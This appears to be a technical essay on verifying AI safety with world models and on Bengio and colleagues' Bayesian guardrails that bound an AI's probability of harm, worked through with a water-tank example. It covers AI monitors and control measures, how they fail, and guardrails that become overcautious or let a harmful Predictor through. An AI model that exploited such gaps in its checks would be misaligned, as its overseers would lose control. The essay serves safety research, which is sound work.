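Ammann gives a more practical reply in the interview. She does not expect models of complex domains to be exactly right, and wants them to account for their uncertainty, even if that makes them somewhat too cautious. After deployment, the system would keep comparing observations with the model's predictions and switch to a more conservative backup if they diverged. The tank's controller, for example, could switch to slow fills whenever the measured level diverged from the prediction. This would catch many valve faults but would work less well for sensor faults, because the faulty sensor would also supply the measurements.

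Caution can also lead a verifier to reject safe outputs. A critic in the online discussion gives the example of an AI system that writes software. If the world model cannot distinguish secure code from code with an undiscovered vulnerability, a cautious verifier has to reject all the code. The critic argues that the model would need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI system to tell the two apart.

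A defender replies that the model needs to predict only the variables in the safety specification, and only for the outputs the system may produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the earth's climate. Similarly, a detailed model of the human body might be enough to prove whether a new drug is harmful, even if the AI that designed the drug knows a lot that the model leaves out. The critic answers that almost anything in the world could influence the variables in the specification, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting everything.

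Who is right depends on how far the specification can be separated from the rest of the world. A tank has a few pipes and one sensor, so engineers can find most of the ways outside events affect it. An AI system that writes software for strangers or advises millions of people cannot be separated in this way, and the critic's argument is much stronger there. The defender accepts that more ambitious specifications may need a very capable world model.

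The complexity objection is weaker against a learned posterior at Level 2, because a network can learn regularities for which scientists have no complete rules. But complexity also makes the credence test less informative, because the more complicated the domain, the more likely it is that experts do not know to ask about the theory that matters.

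## What a verifier needs from a world model

Verifiers differ in how much access they need to a world model. The least demanding only run it as a simulator, while the most demanding need inequalities that hold across whole regions of its states. A learned predictor can easily produce simulated runs but struggles to provide almost anything else a verifier might need, so whether it can serve as the world model depends heavily on the verifier.

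### Counting failures in simulated runs

Statistical model checking estimates an event's probability by running the model many times and counting the runs in which the event occurs. For the tank, each run simulates a day of 24 fills, and the verifier records whether the tank overflowed. The verifier uses only the results of these runs, so the model can be a network or a table.

Hoeffding's inequality determines how many runs it needs. Let $p$ be the model's probability of an overflow during the day and $\hat{p}$ the fraction of $n$ independent runs in which one happens. Then

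$$P\big(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

An error below 0.01 with 95% confidence requires the right-hand side to be at most 0.05 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which takes 18,445 runs. The number of runs does not depend on how many states the model has, which makes the method attractive for large models, but halving the error takes four times as many runs.

An estimate with an error of 0.01 is useless if the limit on the probability of harm is one in a million. The verifier can instead look for a long series of runs without a failure. If each run fails with probability $p$, the probability of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. For a $p$ of one in a million, this drops to 5% after about 3 million runs. A million runs are too few, because a self-driving car that fails once in a million miles on average still has a 37% chance of a clean million-mile record, if each mile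 counts as an independent trial. Dalrymple and colleagues treat such a record as evidence of a lower failure rate.

Simulating days takes much less time than driving real miles. If a network took a hundredth of a second per fill, simulating 3 million days of 24 fills each would take 200 hours on one processor, and many processors could share the work.

Sampling requires the model to be fully probabilistic. If the model returns a set of distributions, as the formal definition allows, a verifier cannot draw a run until someone picks one distribution from the set, and runs from that distribution provide no information about the others.

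### Why one-step answers are not enough

Suppose a network returns the correct posterior predictive for a fast fill, 0.0057. The obvious way to simulate a day of fast fills is to query it 24 times and generate an overflow with probability 0.0057 each time. The probability of at least one overflow then comes to

$$1 - (1 - 0.0057)^{24} \approx 0.128$$

This is wrong, because the tank does not get a new valve and a new sensor before every fill. Whichever theory is true in the morning is still true in the evening. The correct calculation works out the whole day under each theory and averages only at the end. If $h_T$ is the chance of an overflow on one fast fill under theory $T$, the result is

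$$\sum_T P(T \mid D)\big[1 - (1-h_T)^{24}\big] \approx 0.90 \times 0.0237 + 0.09 \times 0.384 + 0.01 \times 0.9998 \approx 0.066$$

The true figure is about half the naive simulation's estimate. A drifting sensor would cause about seven overflows in a single day of fast fills, but the naive simulation spreads them over many days. More runs would not correct this error, and after 18,445 of them the verifier's estimate would be precise but still too high.

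In this case the mistake makes the tank look more dangerous than it is, and a cautious engineer might live with that. With a different specification, the same mistake hides danger. Suppose the plant has two tanks with valves and sensors from the same batch, so that the same theory applies to both, and a basin underneath that can hold the overflow from one tank but not from two. Harm now means that both tanks overflow on the same fill. Squaring the predictive gives $0.0057^2 \approx 0.000032$. With a shared theory, the probability is

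$$0.90 \times 0.001^2 + 0.09 \times 0.02^2 + 0.01 \times 0.30^2 \approx 0.00094$$

or about 29 times more. Nearly all of it comes from the drifting sensor.

Safety engineers rely on this kind of multiplication when they install a backup. Dalrymple and colleagues give the rule that if two redundant components each fail at most once in $n$ uses, they fail together at most once in $n^2$ uses, provided the failures are independent. Their examples are a car that detects objects with several types of sensor and an ensemble of different models that look for malicious inputs. The independence assumption would be hard to defend for two networks trained on the same data, since both could have missed the same theory.

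The difference between the two answers for the basin, about 0.0009, is the variance of $h_T$ across the theories. A posterior predictive gives only the mean of $h_T$. If all three theories had given a fast fill a risk of 0.0057, the predictive would have been the same and squaring it would have been correct. So a network can give exactly the right risk for a single fill without giving the verifier enough information to calculate the risk of two. The verifier also has to separate uncertainty about which theory is true, which the fills share, from chance given the theory, which is independent for each fill.

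A network that samples theories can provide this if the verifier draws one theory at the start of each run and keeps it until the end. A network that returns only probabilities can also give the right answer if each query includes what has already happened. An overflow in the first tank raises the posterior weight of the drifting sensor from 0.01 to 0.53. The predictive probability of an overflow in the second tank then rises from 0.0057 to 0.164, so the probability that both overflow is $0.0057 \times 0.164 \approx 0.00094$. Similarly, 23 fast fills without an overflow lower the predictive probability of an overflow on the next one to 0.0021. The 2026 Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so the user would have to put the history into the context every time, and the network would have to update correctly on histories much longer than the ones it may have seen in training.

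### Calculating the probability exactly

Probabilistic model checking replaces sampling with calculation. It needs a finite list of states and the probability of each transition between them. For the tank, a state can consist of the true theory and whether the tank has overflowed yet. Let $V_k(T)$ be the probability of at least one overflow in the next $k$ fast fills if theory $T$ is true. With no fills left, $V_0(T) = 0$, and before that

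$$V_k(T) = h_T + (1 - h_T)\,V_{k-1}(T)$$

The tank overflows on the next fill or a later one. After 24 rounds, the three values are 0.0237, 0.384 and 0.9998, and their weighted average is again 0.066, this time without sampling error.

The same method can bound the probability of overflow for every possible controller. At each step, the verifier tries both a fast and a slow fill and keeps the larger probability. The bound is pessimistic because it allows even for a controller that knows which theory is true and uses that knowledge to cause an overflow.

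The state has to include the theory, even though nobody observes it. Without it, the formula would use 0.0057 at every step and return 0.128. The states could record the history of overflows instead, but 24 fills have $2^{24}$ possible histories, about 17 million, whereas three theories with two conditions each make six states. Exact verification is therefore much more practical with explicit theories than with a network that takes in the history and returns a probability.

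A sampler of theories gives the verifier part of what it needs. The verifier can use any sampled theory that comes with equations or probabilities directly in its calculation, but the sample may leave out some theories. A video simulator is of little use to the verifier because its states are images, and there are far too many possible images to list.

### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

Engineers rarely know transition probabilities exactly. Robust checking lets them give a range for each probability and finds the worst case over all values in those ranges. An interval Markov model is a finite-state model with ranges in place of exact probabilities.

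Suppose tests had shown that a fast fill overflows with a probability between 0.0005 and 0.002 if the valve is normal, between 0.01 and 0.04 if it sticks, and between 0.2 and 0.5 if the sensor drifts. With the same posterior weights as before, the probability of an overflow during a day of fast fills would be between 0.040 and 0.108. If the specification allowed a probability of up to 0.12, the controller would pass wherever the true values fell in these ranges.

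This conclusion depends on the ranges being sound, which means that the true probabilities lie inside them. A network can output a range instead of a single number. For example, it could sample many theories and report the range that covers the middle 95% of their overflow probabilities. For a fast fill, that range would run from 0.001 to 0.02, which leaves out the drifting sensor because that theory has a weight of only 0.01. Even a range that covered every sampled theory would still be a prediction, and someone would have to prove a bound on the network's error to turn it into a sound range.

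A range can also be sound but too wide to be useful. If the model drops the theories and gives one range for any fast fill, that range has to run from 0.001 to 0.30. The verifier must then allow for a probability of 0.30 at every fill, and its worst case for the day is 0.9998, compared with 0.108 when the state included the theory.

### Certificates that cover whole regions

The water level is continuous, so a verifier can't list all its values. It can check a certificate instead. Ammann describes a neural certificate as a compact mathematical object whose existence implies the property being verified, and which takes far less computation to check than to find.

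The simplest kind, a barrier function, involves no probabilities. It is a function of the state that is negative at the start, is zero or positive in every unsafe state, and can never go from negative to zero or above. Suppose the tank is two metres high and, as before, the inlet can raise the water by at most one centimetre a second. If $x$ is the level in metres and $\tau$ the number of seconds until the inlet closes, a suitable function is

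$$B(x, \tau) = x + 0.01\,\tau - 2$$

Each second, $x$ rises by at most 0.01 and $0.01\,\tau$ falls by exactly 0.01, so $B$ never increases. At the brim, $x = 2$, so $B$ cannot be negative. A fill that starts with a negative $B$ therefore cannot overflow. With half a metre of water and a fill of 120 seconds, for example, $B$ starts at $-0.3$. The argument covers every water level and every pattern of flow during the fill.

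The proof assumes that the inlet valve closes on time without sticking and that the tank really contains half a metre of water. It still holds if the sensor error is small enough. If the reading could be 0.2 metres too low, $B$ would start at no more than $-0.1$ and the tank would still be safe, but a possible error of 0.4 metres would make the proof fail.

When chance plays a role, the corresponding tool is a supermartingale, a randomly changing quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never greater than its present value. A gambler's money is an example if the odds are fair or worse. To certify safety, the verifier uses a function $V$ of the state that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. The condition it checks is

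$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s\big] \le V(s) \quad \text{for every safe state } s$$

If this holds, the probability $q$ of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most $V(s_0)$, the value at the start. $V$ is at least 1 at the moment the system reaches an unsafe state and at least 0 otherwise, so its expected value is at least $q$. That expected value cannot have grown since the start, so $q$ is at most $V(s_0)$.

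Take the tank again, with $k$ fast fills left in the day. Let $V$ be 1 after an overflow and otherwise $k h_T$, or 1 if $k h_T$ is larger than 1. The next fill overflows with probability $h_T$, and if it does not, $k-1$ fills remain. As long as $k h_T$ is at most 1, the expected next value is

$$h_T \times 1 + (1-h_T)(k-1)h_T \;\le\; h_T + (k-1)h_T \;=\; k h_T$$

When $k h_T$ is larger than 1, $V$ is 1 and cannot rise, so the condition holds in every state. With 24 fills left, $V$ is 0.024 for the normal valve, 0.48 for the sticking valve and 1 for the drifting sensor. The weighted average, about 0.075, is a proven upper bound on the day's risk. It is slightly higher than the exact risk of 0.066, but one line of algebra is enough to check it.

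That line of algebra covers all the states because the table gives one $h_T$ for each theory. If the risk also depended on the water level, the inequality would have to hold at every level from empty to full, and testing even a million levels would leave gaps between them. To cover the levels in between, the verifier needs a bound on how fast the difference between the two sides of the inequality can change. For example, suppose it tests one level per millimetre and the difference changes by at most 2 per metre. Every level is then within half a millimetre of a tested one, so if the inequality holds with a margin of 0.001 at the tested levels, it holds at all the others.

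A learned predictor makes predictions for one state at a time. Predictions at any finite number of states cannot establish how fast the predictions might change between those states. A guarantee about a whole region has to come from another source, such as a physical law or an analysis of the network's weights.

### Searching the theories by branch and bound

Bengio would prefer a proof that no plausible theory predicts major harm, which amounts to an exhaustive search of the theories. Branch and bound is the standard way to search a space too large to check item by item. The verifier calculates an upper bound on the harm for a whole class of theories. If the bound is low enough, it can discard the class without checking its members individually. If not, it splits the class and repeats the calculation on each part.

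Suppose the sensor could drift by anything from 0 to 8 millimetres a day, and the verifier has to show that a fast fill never has more than a 0.25 chance of causing an overflow. A crude upper bound for the whole range is 0.32, which is too high to prove this. The verifier splits the range in the middle and gets bounds of 0.11 for the lower half and 0.27 for the upper half. Only the upper half's bound is still above 0.25, so the verifier splits that half at 6 millimetres and gets 0.17 and 0.24, which completes the proof. Computing five bounds was enough to cover infinitely many theories, one for each possible drift rate.

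To calculate each bound, the verifier usually relaxes the problem by replacing the class of theories with a larger set that is easier to handle. This can only overestimate the harm, so the proof remains valid. But if the relaxation is too loose, the verifier keeps splitting without making progress toward a proof.

Either way, the theories must be in a form that the verifier can list or divide into classes. Draws from a posterior are not enough, because 10,000 draws without a dangerous theory do not prove that there isn't one. A sampler that builds each theory piece by piece is somewhat better, because the verifier can use the probabilities of the first few choices to calculate the total weight of all theories that begin with them. The verifier can then skip any class with a tiny weight, which adds at most that weight to the bound on the average harm, just as leaving theories unaudited does.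 But if the network wrongly gives a dangerous theory almost no weight, the verifier will skip the class that contains it.

### Why networks are hard to check

A verifier can inspect a network's weights, so it could try to prove a limit on the network's answers over a whole region of inputs, such as every starting level under half a metre. Many networks consist of weighted sums and ReLUs, units that leave a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If the verifier fixes which ReLUs receive positive inputs, the whole network becomes a linear function, which standard methods can check quickly. But $n$ ReLUs allow up to $2^n$ combinations of positive and negative inputs.

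*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This result concerns the worst case, and the paper's algorithm did prove some properties of 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For example, it proved that the networks always report the path as clear if the other aircraft is far enough away. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and so up to $2^{300}$ (about $10^{90}$) combinations of on and off states. The algorithm puts off deciding whether each ReLU is on or off for as long as possible, and in practice it could leave many of them undecided. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls the approach promising but notes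 that it may still take exponentially long.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that this algorithm is a form of branch and bound, with ReLU states in place of theories. For example, a network might take a number $x$ between $-1$ and 1 and add the outputs of two ReLUs, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$. Each output is at most 1, so a quick bound on the sum is 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two are never positive together. If the verifier splits the problem into positive and negative $x$, one ReLU is zero in each half, so the bound drops to 1. In a large network, thousands of ReLUs may need such a split.

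The annual competition VNN-COMP tracks progress in neural network verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 of them. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The 18 problems on this network were to determine whether small changes to the pixels could change the classification, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved all of them.

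But size is a poor guide to difficulty. Small changes to an image leave many ReLUs in the same state, and the verifier doesn't need to split those. On two vision transformers with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, the same tool solved 61.5% of 200 problems. Transformers are the architecture behind language models, and they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks do. Another tool, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200. That result is hard to trust, because the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that approved everything would also have got full marks. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same largest network and the same small transformers as the year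 before.

Most of these problems concern small neighbourhoods around individual inputs. A safety certificate has to hold over the whole state space, and the networks in the benchmark for such certificates have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables. Another benchmark comes close to using a learned world model. It contains a controller for a small drone, a candidate function for proving that the drone stays stable, and a network trained to approximate how the drone moves. Together these have 275 parameters. The two best tools settled all 80 problems, 68 with a proof and 12 with a counterexample. The proofs apply to the learned approximation, so extending them to a real drone would require a bound on the approximation error.

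A learned predictor for open-ended questions would be far larger than either of the two vision transformers. A language model with a billion parameters is small by current standards, but it has over 13,000 times as many parameters as the larger of the two.

In the competition's main set of benchmarks, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Such errors need not matter in guaranteed-safe AI if the tool also produces a proof that a small trusted program can check. The competition doesn't yet require such proofs, and Ladner and colleagues describe them as a longer-term goal. They would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, which came second and which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. Vibecheck gave no incorrect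 answers in the main set, but that doesn't prove that it is correct in general.

The table below sets out what each kind of verifier requires and how much of it a learned predictor can supply.

| Verifier | Access required | Does a learned predictor supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model checking | Independent simulated runs, each with one theory throughout | Yes, if it samples theories or correctly takes the history into account |
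| Probabilistic model checking | A finite list of states and exact transition probabilities | Partly, if it samples formal theories, though some may be missing; otherwise no |
| Robust checking | Ranges that contain the true transition probabilities | No: its ranges are predictions until someone proves an error bound |
| Barrier functions and supermartingales | Inequalities that hold at every state in a region | No: it answers for one state at a time |
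| Branch and bound over theories | Theories that the verifier can list or bound in whole classes | Partly: it can supply theories and weights, but a dangerous theory may be missing |
| Neural network verification | The weights of a network small enough to analyse | Only for small networks, and the proof covers the network's answers, not the world |

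## Bounding the probability of harm directly from the posterior

A system can avoid many of these demands by checking each action just before taking it, instead of proving in advance that its whole policy is safe. This run-time check, or guardrail, needs only an upper bound on the probability that one action causes harm in the current situation. For the tank, the guardrail needs to check the next fill only at the current water level, not at every possible level.

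Learned world models can already help prevent harmful actions, though without a proven bound on the probability of harm. The guardrail in *DreamGuard* (2026), which monitors language-model agents, scored 96.3% on the SafetyDrift benchmark for intervening before the first hazardous action. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use the posterior over theories to bound the probability of harm under the true theory, even though nobody knows which theory that is.

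Suppose the plant wants to reject any fill with more than a 0.01 chance of an overflow. The posterior predictive probability of an overflow during a fast fill is 0.0057, so a guardrail that relied on it would accept the fill. But if the sensor drifts, the true probability is 0.30. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, but nobody knows which one. If the guardrail averages their estimates, the others can outweigh the one member who correctly foresees harm. Using the highest estimate never understates the risk, but a single member with a far-fetched theory could then block every action. The bounds therefore use only theories that remain plausible given the data, and the difficulty is defining "plausible" so that the true theory qualifies.

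### When the true theory comes to dominate

The simplest case is i.i.d. data, where each record is an independent draw from the same distribution. Bengio and colleagues assume a countable list of theories, which may be infinite as long as its members can be numbered. The list must include the true theory, with a prior probability above zero, and no two theories may give the same distribution over observations. Under these assumptions, the posterior probability of the true theory converges to 1, a result known as posterior consistency.

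To see why, compare the true theory $T^*$ with one rival $T$ after $t$ records $z_1, \dots, z_t$:

$$\log\frac{P(T^*\mid D)}{P(T\mid D)}=\log\frac{P(T^*)}{P(T)}+\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{P(z_i\mid T^*)}{P(z_i\mid T)}$$

Each record adds a term whose average under the true theory is positive, so the sum grows without limit and the rival theory's share of the posterior approaches zero. Suppose the valve does in fact stick, but a normal valve starts out ten times as probable as a sticking one. A fast fill adds 0.041 to the sum on average, so about 56 fast fills would make the two theories equally probable.

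An infinite list needs a stronger argument, because each rival's probability could shrink toward zero while their total stayed large. Bengio and colleagues use a theorem by Joseph Doob, which shows that the posterior can fail to converge on the true theory only if that theory belongs to a set with a total prior of zero. On a countable list, a true theory with a positive prior cannot belong to such a set. But if the sensor's drift rate could be any real number, each exact rate would have a prior of zero and the argument would fail.

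The true theory must also have some prior weight. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories with any prior weight are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. The posterior will keep swinging between near-certainty in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other, however long the tossing continues.

Once the true theory has a higher posterior than any rival, a bound on harm follows in one line. Let $h_T$ be the probability of harm that theory $T$ gives for the proposed action, and let $\tilde T$ be the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm, $P(T\mid D)\,h_T$. Then

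$$P(T^*\mid D)\,h_{\tilde T}\;\ge\;P(\tilde T\mid D)\,h_{\tilde T}\;\ge\;P(T^*\mid D)\,h_{T^*}$$

The left inequality holds because the true theory has the highest posterior, and the right one holds because $\tilde T$ has the largest product. Dividing by $P(T^*\mid D)$ gives $h_{T^*}\le h_{\tilde T}$, which is Proposition 3.3 of the paper. For a fast fill, the products are 0.0009 for the normal valve, 0.0018 for the sticking valve and 0.0030 for the drifting sensor. The rule picks the drifting sensor, returns 0.30 and rejects the fill.

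The proposition guarantees that the bound holds from some point onwards, but it gives no way to tell whether that point has passed. Suppose the sensor really drifts, but misleading early records have reduced the drift theory's weight to 0.001. Multiplying that weight by the theory's 0.30 chance of an overflow gives only 0.0003, so the rule picks the sticking-valve theory and returns 0.02, although the true chance is 0.30.

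### A bound that holds from the start

The records of a working controller are not i.i.d., because its past observations affect its next actions. For this case, Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory's posterior is unlikely ever to fall very far, which is enough to bound the probability of harm. They claim that the posterior rises to 1 only for i.i.d. data.

The proof follows the quantity $W=1/P(T^*\mid D)$, which gets larger as the data count against the true theory. Suppose the sensor drifts and that theory has a weight of 0.01, so $W=100$. A fast fill overflows with probability 0.30, which would raise the weight to 0.53 and reduce $W$ to 1.9. With probability 0.70 there is no overflow, and the weight falls to 0.0070, which makes $W$ about 142. The expected value is

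$$0.30\times1.9+0.70\times142.04\approx100$$

so on average $W$ stays where it was. In general, if $z$ is the next record,

$$\mathbb{E}[W_{\text{next}}]=\sum_z P(z\mid T^*)\,\frac{\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(z\mid T)}{P(T^*\mid D)\,P(z\mid T^*)}\le\frac{1}{P(T^*\mid D)}=W$$

The factor $P(z\mid T^*)$ cancels, and what remains in the numerator adds up to at most 1. $W$ is therefore a supermartingale, like the certificates for the tank. By Ville's inequality, a supermartingale that is never negative has at most a $1/k$ chance of ever reaching $k$ times its starting value. Setting $k=1/\delta$ gives Proposition 4.2: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. Bengio and colleagues also construct cases that come arbitrarily close to this limit, so improving the guarantee requires further assumptions.

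A guardrail can therefore ignore theories whose weight has fallen below that level. To form the cautious set, list the theories from the most to the least probable and choose a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The $n$th theory belongs to the set if

$$P(T_n\mid D)\ge\alpha\sum_{m\le n}P(T_m\mid D)$$

that is, if it has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and everything above it. That combined weight is at most 1, so any theory with a weight of at least $\alpha$ qualifies. Proposition 4.5 follows: if $\alpha<\delta P(T^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the highest probability of harm in the cautious set is at least the true one. This holds for every action at every step, so the confidence does not erode as the guardrail checks more actions.

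### The tank at a limit of 0.01

| Rule | Theories used | Estimate for a fast fill | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive | All three, averaged | 0.0057 | Accept |
| Cautious set, $\alpha=0.05$ | Normal valve, sticking valve | 0.02 | Reject |
| Cautious set, $\alpha=0.004$ | All three | 0.30 | Reject |
| Proposition 3.3 | Drifting sensor | 0.30 | Reject |

At $\alpha=0.05$, the sticking valve qualifies because 0.09 is more than 5% of 0.99, but the drifting sensor does not because 0.01 is less than 5% of 1. The decision is the same for both values of $\alpha$. With a limit of 0.05 instead of 0.01, however, using the smaller set would mean wrongly accepting a fast fill if the sensor drifted.

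The confidence each value of $\alpha$ gives depends on the prior of the true theory. If that prior is 0.1, the proposition guarantees a correct bound with probability $1-0.05/0.1=50\%$ at $\alpha=0.05$ and $1-0.004/0.1=96\%$ at $\alpha=0.004$.

The 50% figure applies whichever theory is true, provided that theory's prior was at least 0.1, even if the rest of the prior was badly chosen. A Bayesian might still call it far too pessimistic, since the two theories in the smaller set have a combined posterior of 0.99, but that posterior depends on the prior being well chosen. An engineer who fully trusts the prior has little reason to go beyond the posterior predictive. The cautious set is needed when the engineer trusts only that the prior included the true theory.

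The requirement on the prior becomes severe for a rich space of theories. Under the prior Bengio suggested in his 2024 post, which halves with every extra bit, a theory of 100 bits (about a dozen characters of text) would have a prior weight of about $10^{-30}$. For 96% confidence, $\alpha$ would then have to be about $3\times10^{-32}$. If the top theory has a posterior weight of 0.90, the cautious set can contain at most 27 theories at $\alpha=0.004$, but could contain more than $10^{30}$ at $\alpha=3\times10^{-32}$.

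The estimate also depends on the language used to write the theories. Suppose we split the drifting-sensor theory into ten possible drift rates, each with a weight of 0.001. At $\alpha=0.004$, all ten drop out and the estimate for a fast fill falls to 0.02, although nothing about the tank has changed. The proposition remains correct, because each rate also has a tenth of the prior and so needs a smaller $\alpha$. But a fixed $\alpha$ offers less protection the more finely the theories divide the possibilities.

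### The cost of caution

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, since simple theories that wrongly predict harm may not be ruled out even by large amounts of data. In the tank, the guardrail slows the learning that would show fast fills to be safe. At $\alpha=0.004$, the highest risk any theory gives a slow fill is 0.002, so the guardrail allows slow fills. After 465 slow fills without an overflow (about 19 days), the drifting-sensor theory would leave the cautious set. The estimate for a fast fill would then be 0.02, still above the limit. Ruling out the sticking valve would take about four years of slow fills without an overflow, because both valve theories predict that slow fills almost never overflow. A week of fast fills without an overflow would rule it out, but the guardrail blocks fast fills.

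The paper suggests having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. At the plant, an operator could supervise a few days of fast fills or inspect the valve.

Some theories remain indistinguishable however many records arrive. For example, one theory might define harm as the tank overflowing, and another as the alarm recording an overflow. They agree on every observation as long as the alarm works, so the data cannot favour either. The assumptions for i.i.d. data rule out such pairs, but the cautious-set result allows them. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories remain in the set until the alarm first fails. If the theory about real overflows also treats tampering with the alarm as harmful, the guardrail can reject an action that would disable the alarm even if no one has seen such tampering before.

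### From single actions to a day

Limiting the probability of harm from each action doesn't limit the total probability over many actions. If the sensor drifts, each slow fill has a 0.002 chance of an overflow and passes the check, but the chance of at least one overflow in 24 fills is 0.047.

A risk budget is one remedy. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a gate that subtracts a conservative estimate of each action's risk from a budget. If the estimate exceeds the remaining budget, the gate blocks the action, substitutes a safe default or refers it to a person for approval. With a daily budget of 0.03, the tank's controller could make 15 slow fills at 0.002 each. The guarantee requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all the estimates are high enough simultaneously. Proposition 4.5 provides such estimates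 when the exact posterior is available.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among arms that give random rewards. Each of the 10 arms had ten features that were either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determined which features were rewarded, and an arm's average reward was the number of rewarded features it had. The agent knew each arm's features but had to infer the hidden list from the rewards it received. It started by assigning equal probability to all 1,024 possible lists, each of which served as a theory.

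The bandit exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold. The agent preferred arms with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicted with safety. An episode ended after an explosion, after 25 steps, or when the guardrail rejected every arm. The team ran 10,000 episodes for different limits on the probability of an explosion.

The team compared four guardrails: the posterior predictive, the Proposition 3.3 rule, the cautious set, and a "cheating" guardrail that knew the true theory. Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions at a limit of 0.1 per action, since 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of causing an explosion would cause at least one 93% of the time. The posterior predictive prevented all explosions at low limits but allowed many at higher ones. At those higher limits, it also generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

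The results for the cautious set depended strongly on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ near 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. The extra risk brought more reward up to a point, but at a limit of 0.1 the agent began to lose more reward to early explosions than it gained. For intermediate values of $\alpha$, the cautious set performed much like the posterior predictive, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The Proposition 3.3 rule was about as conservative as the cautious set with a low $\alpha$, even though the bandit's data violated the rule's i.i.d. assumption.

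In a separate run, the agent chose arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions, and the team measured how often the cautious set's estimate was at least the true probability of harm. Each theory had a prior of 1/1,024, so Proposition 4.5 guarantees nothing once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001. For larger values, the estimates were high enough far more often than guaranteed, but this success came from the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, where a guardrail matters most, a large $\alpha$ usually led to an underestimate.

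The experiment also favored the posterior predictive because the agent's prior was exactly right. It was the same uniform distribution from which the team drew each hidden list. The cautious set should have a clearer advantage when the prior is wrong, which the experiment did not test. As Bengio notes in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, these were toy settings in which the Bayesian calculations could be exact. A neural network would have to approximate both the posterior and the cautious set, and the paper warns that the set is much harder to approximate.

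### The 2026 safety theorem

The main theorem about the 2026 Predictor (Theorem 5.26) addresses a different danger, that training could produce a Predictor whose errors add up to serious harm. The Predictor works behind a guardrail of its own, which withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of a chosen harmful event $H$ by more than a threshold. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. To decide whether a Predictor $Q$ is dangerous, Bengio and colleagues compare using it behind this guardrail with never answering at all:

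$$a_H(Q)=\operatorname{logit}P_n(H\mid\text{use guarded }Q)-\operatorname{logit}P_n(H\mid\text{never answer})$$

$P_n$ is the exact posterior given the $n$ training records. $Q$ is dangerous if $a_H(Q)$ exceeds a limit that the designers set for the whole deployment.

The proof sorts all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band. After training, no band can have a dangerous fraction above $C\times R$, so

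$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor})\le C\times R$$

For example, if at most one in a billion Predictors in each band were dangerous at the start, and training multiplied that fraction by at most a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The algebra is simple, but justifying small values for $R$ and $C$ is hard, and in practice no one can compute either directly.

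Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their hypothetical example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail could harm 100 users only by misjudging 100 critical messages to each. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They argue that $C$ is small because training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, and so does not favor dangerous ones.

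The chatbot figure is only an illustration, and it is so small because it assumes independent errors, which the theorem does not. Errors can share a cause. A network that left out the drifting sensor, for example, would underestimate the risk of all 24 fast fills in a day. Bengio and colleagues concede in an appendix that the sparsity can collapse if harmful errors barely affect the loss. They therefore require training to give safety-related questions a minimum weight, so that such errors affect the loss more.

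They also propose trying to refute the assumption by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would show that $R$ is not small, but finding none would not prove that $R$ is small. A weaker result does not need the assumption about $C$, but it applies only in the limit as computation grows without bound and the Predictor approaches the exact posterior.

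Even this fallback assumes that the exact posterior, used behind the guardrail, stays within the limit for the whole deployment. Checking each answer separately does not ensure this, because the risks of many individually acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable total. Bengio and colleagues mention risk budgets as a possible solution but leave the details to future work.

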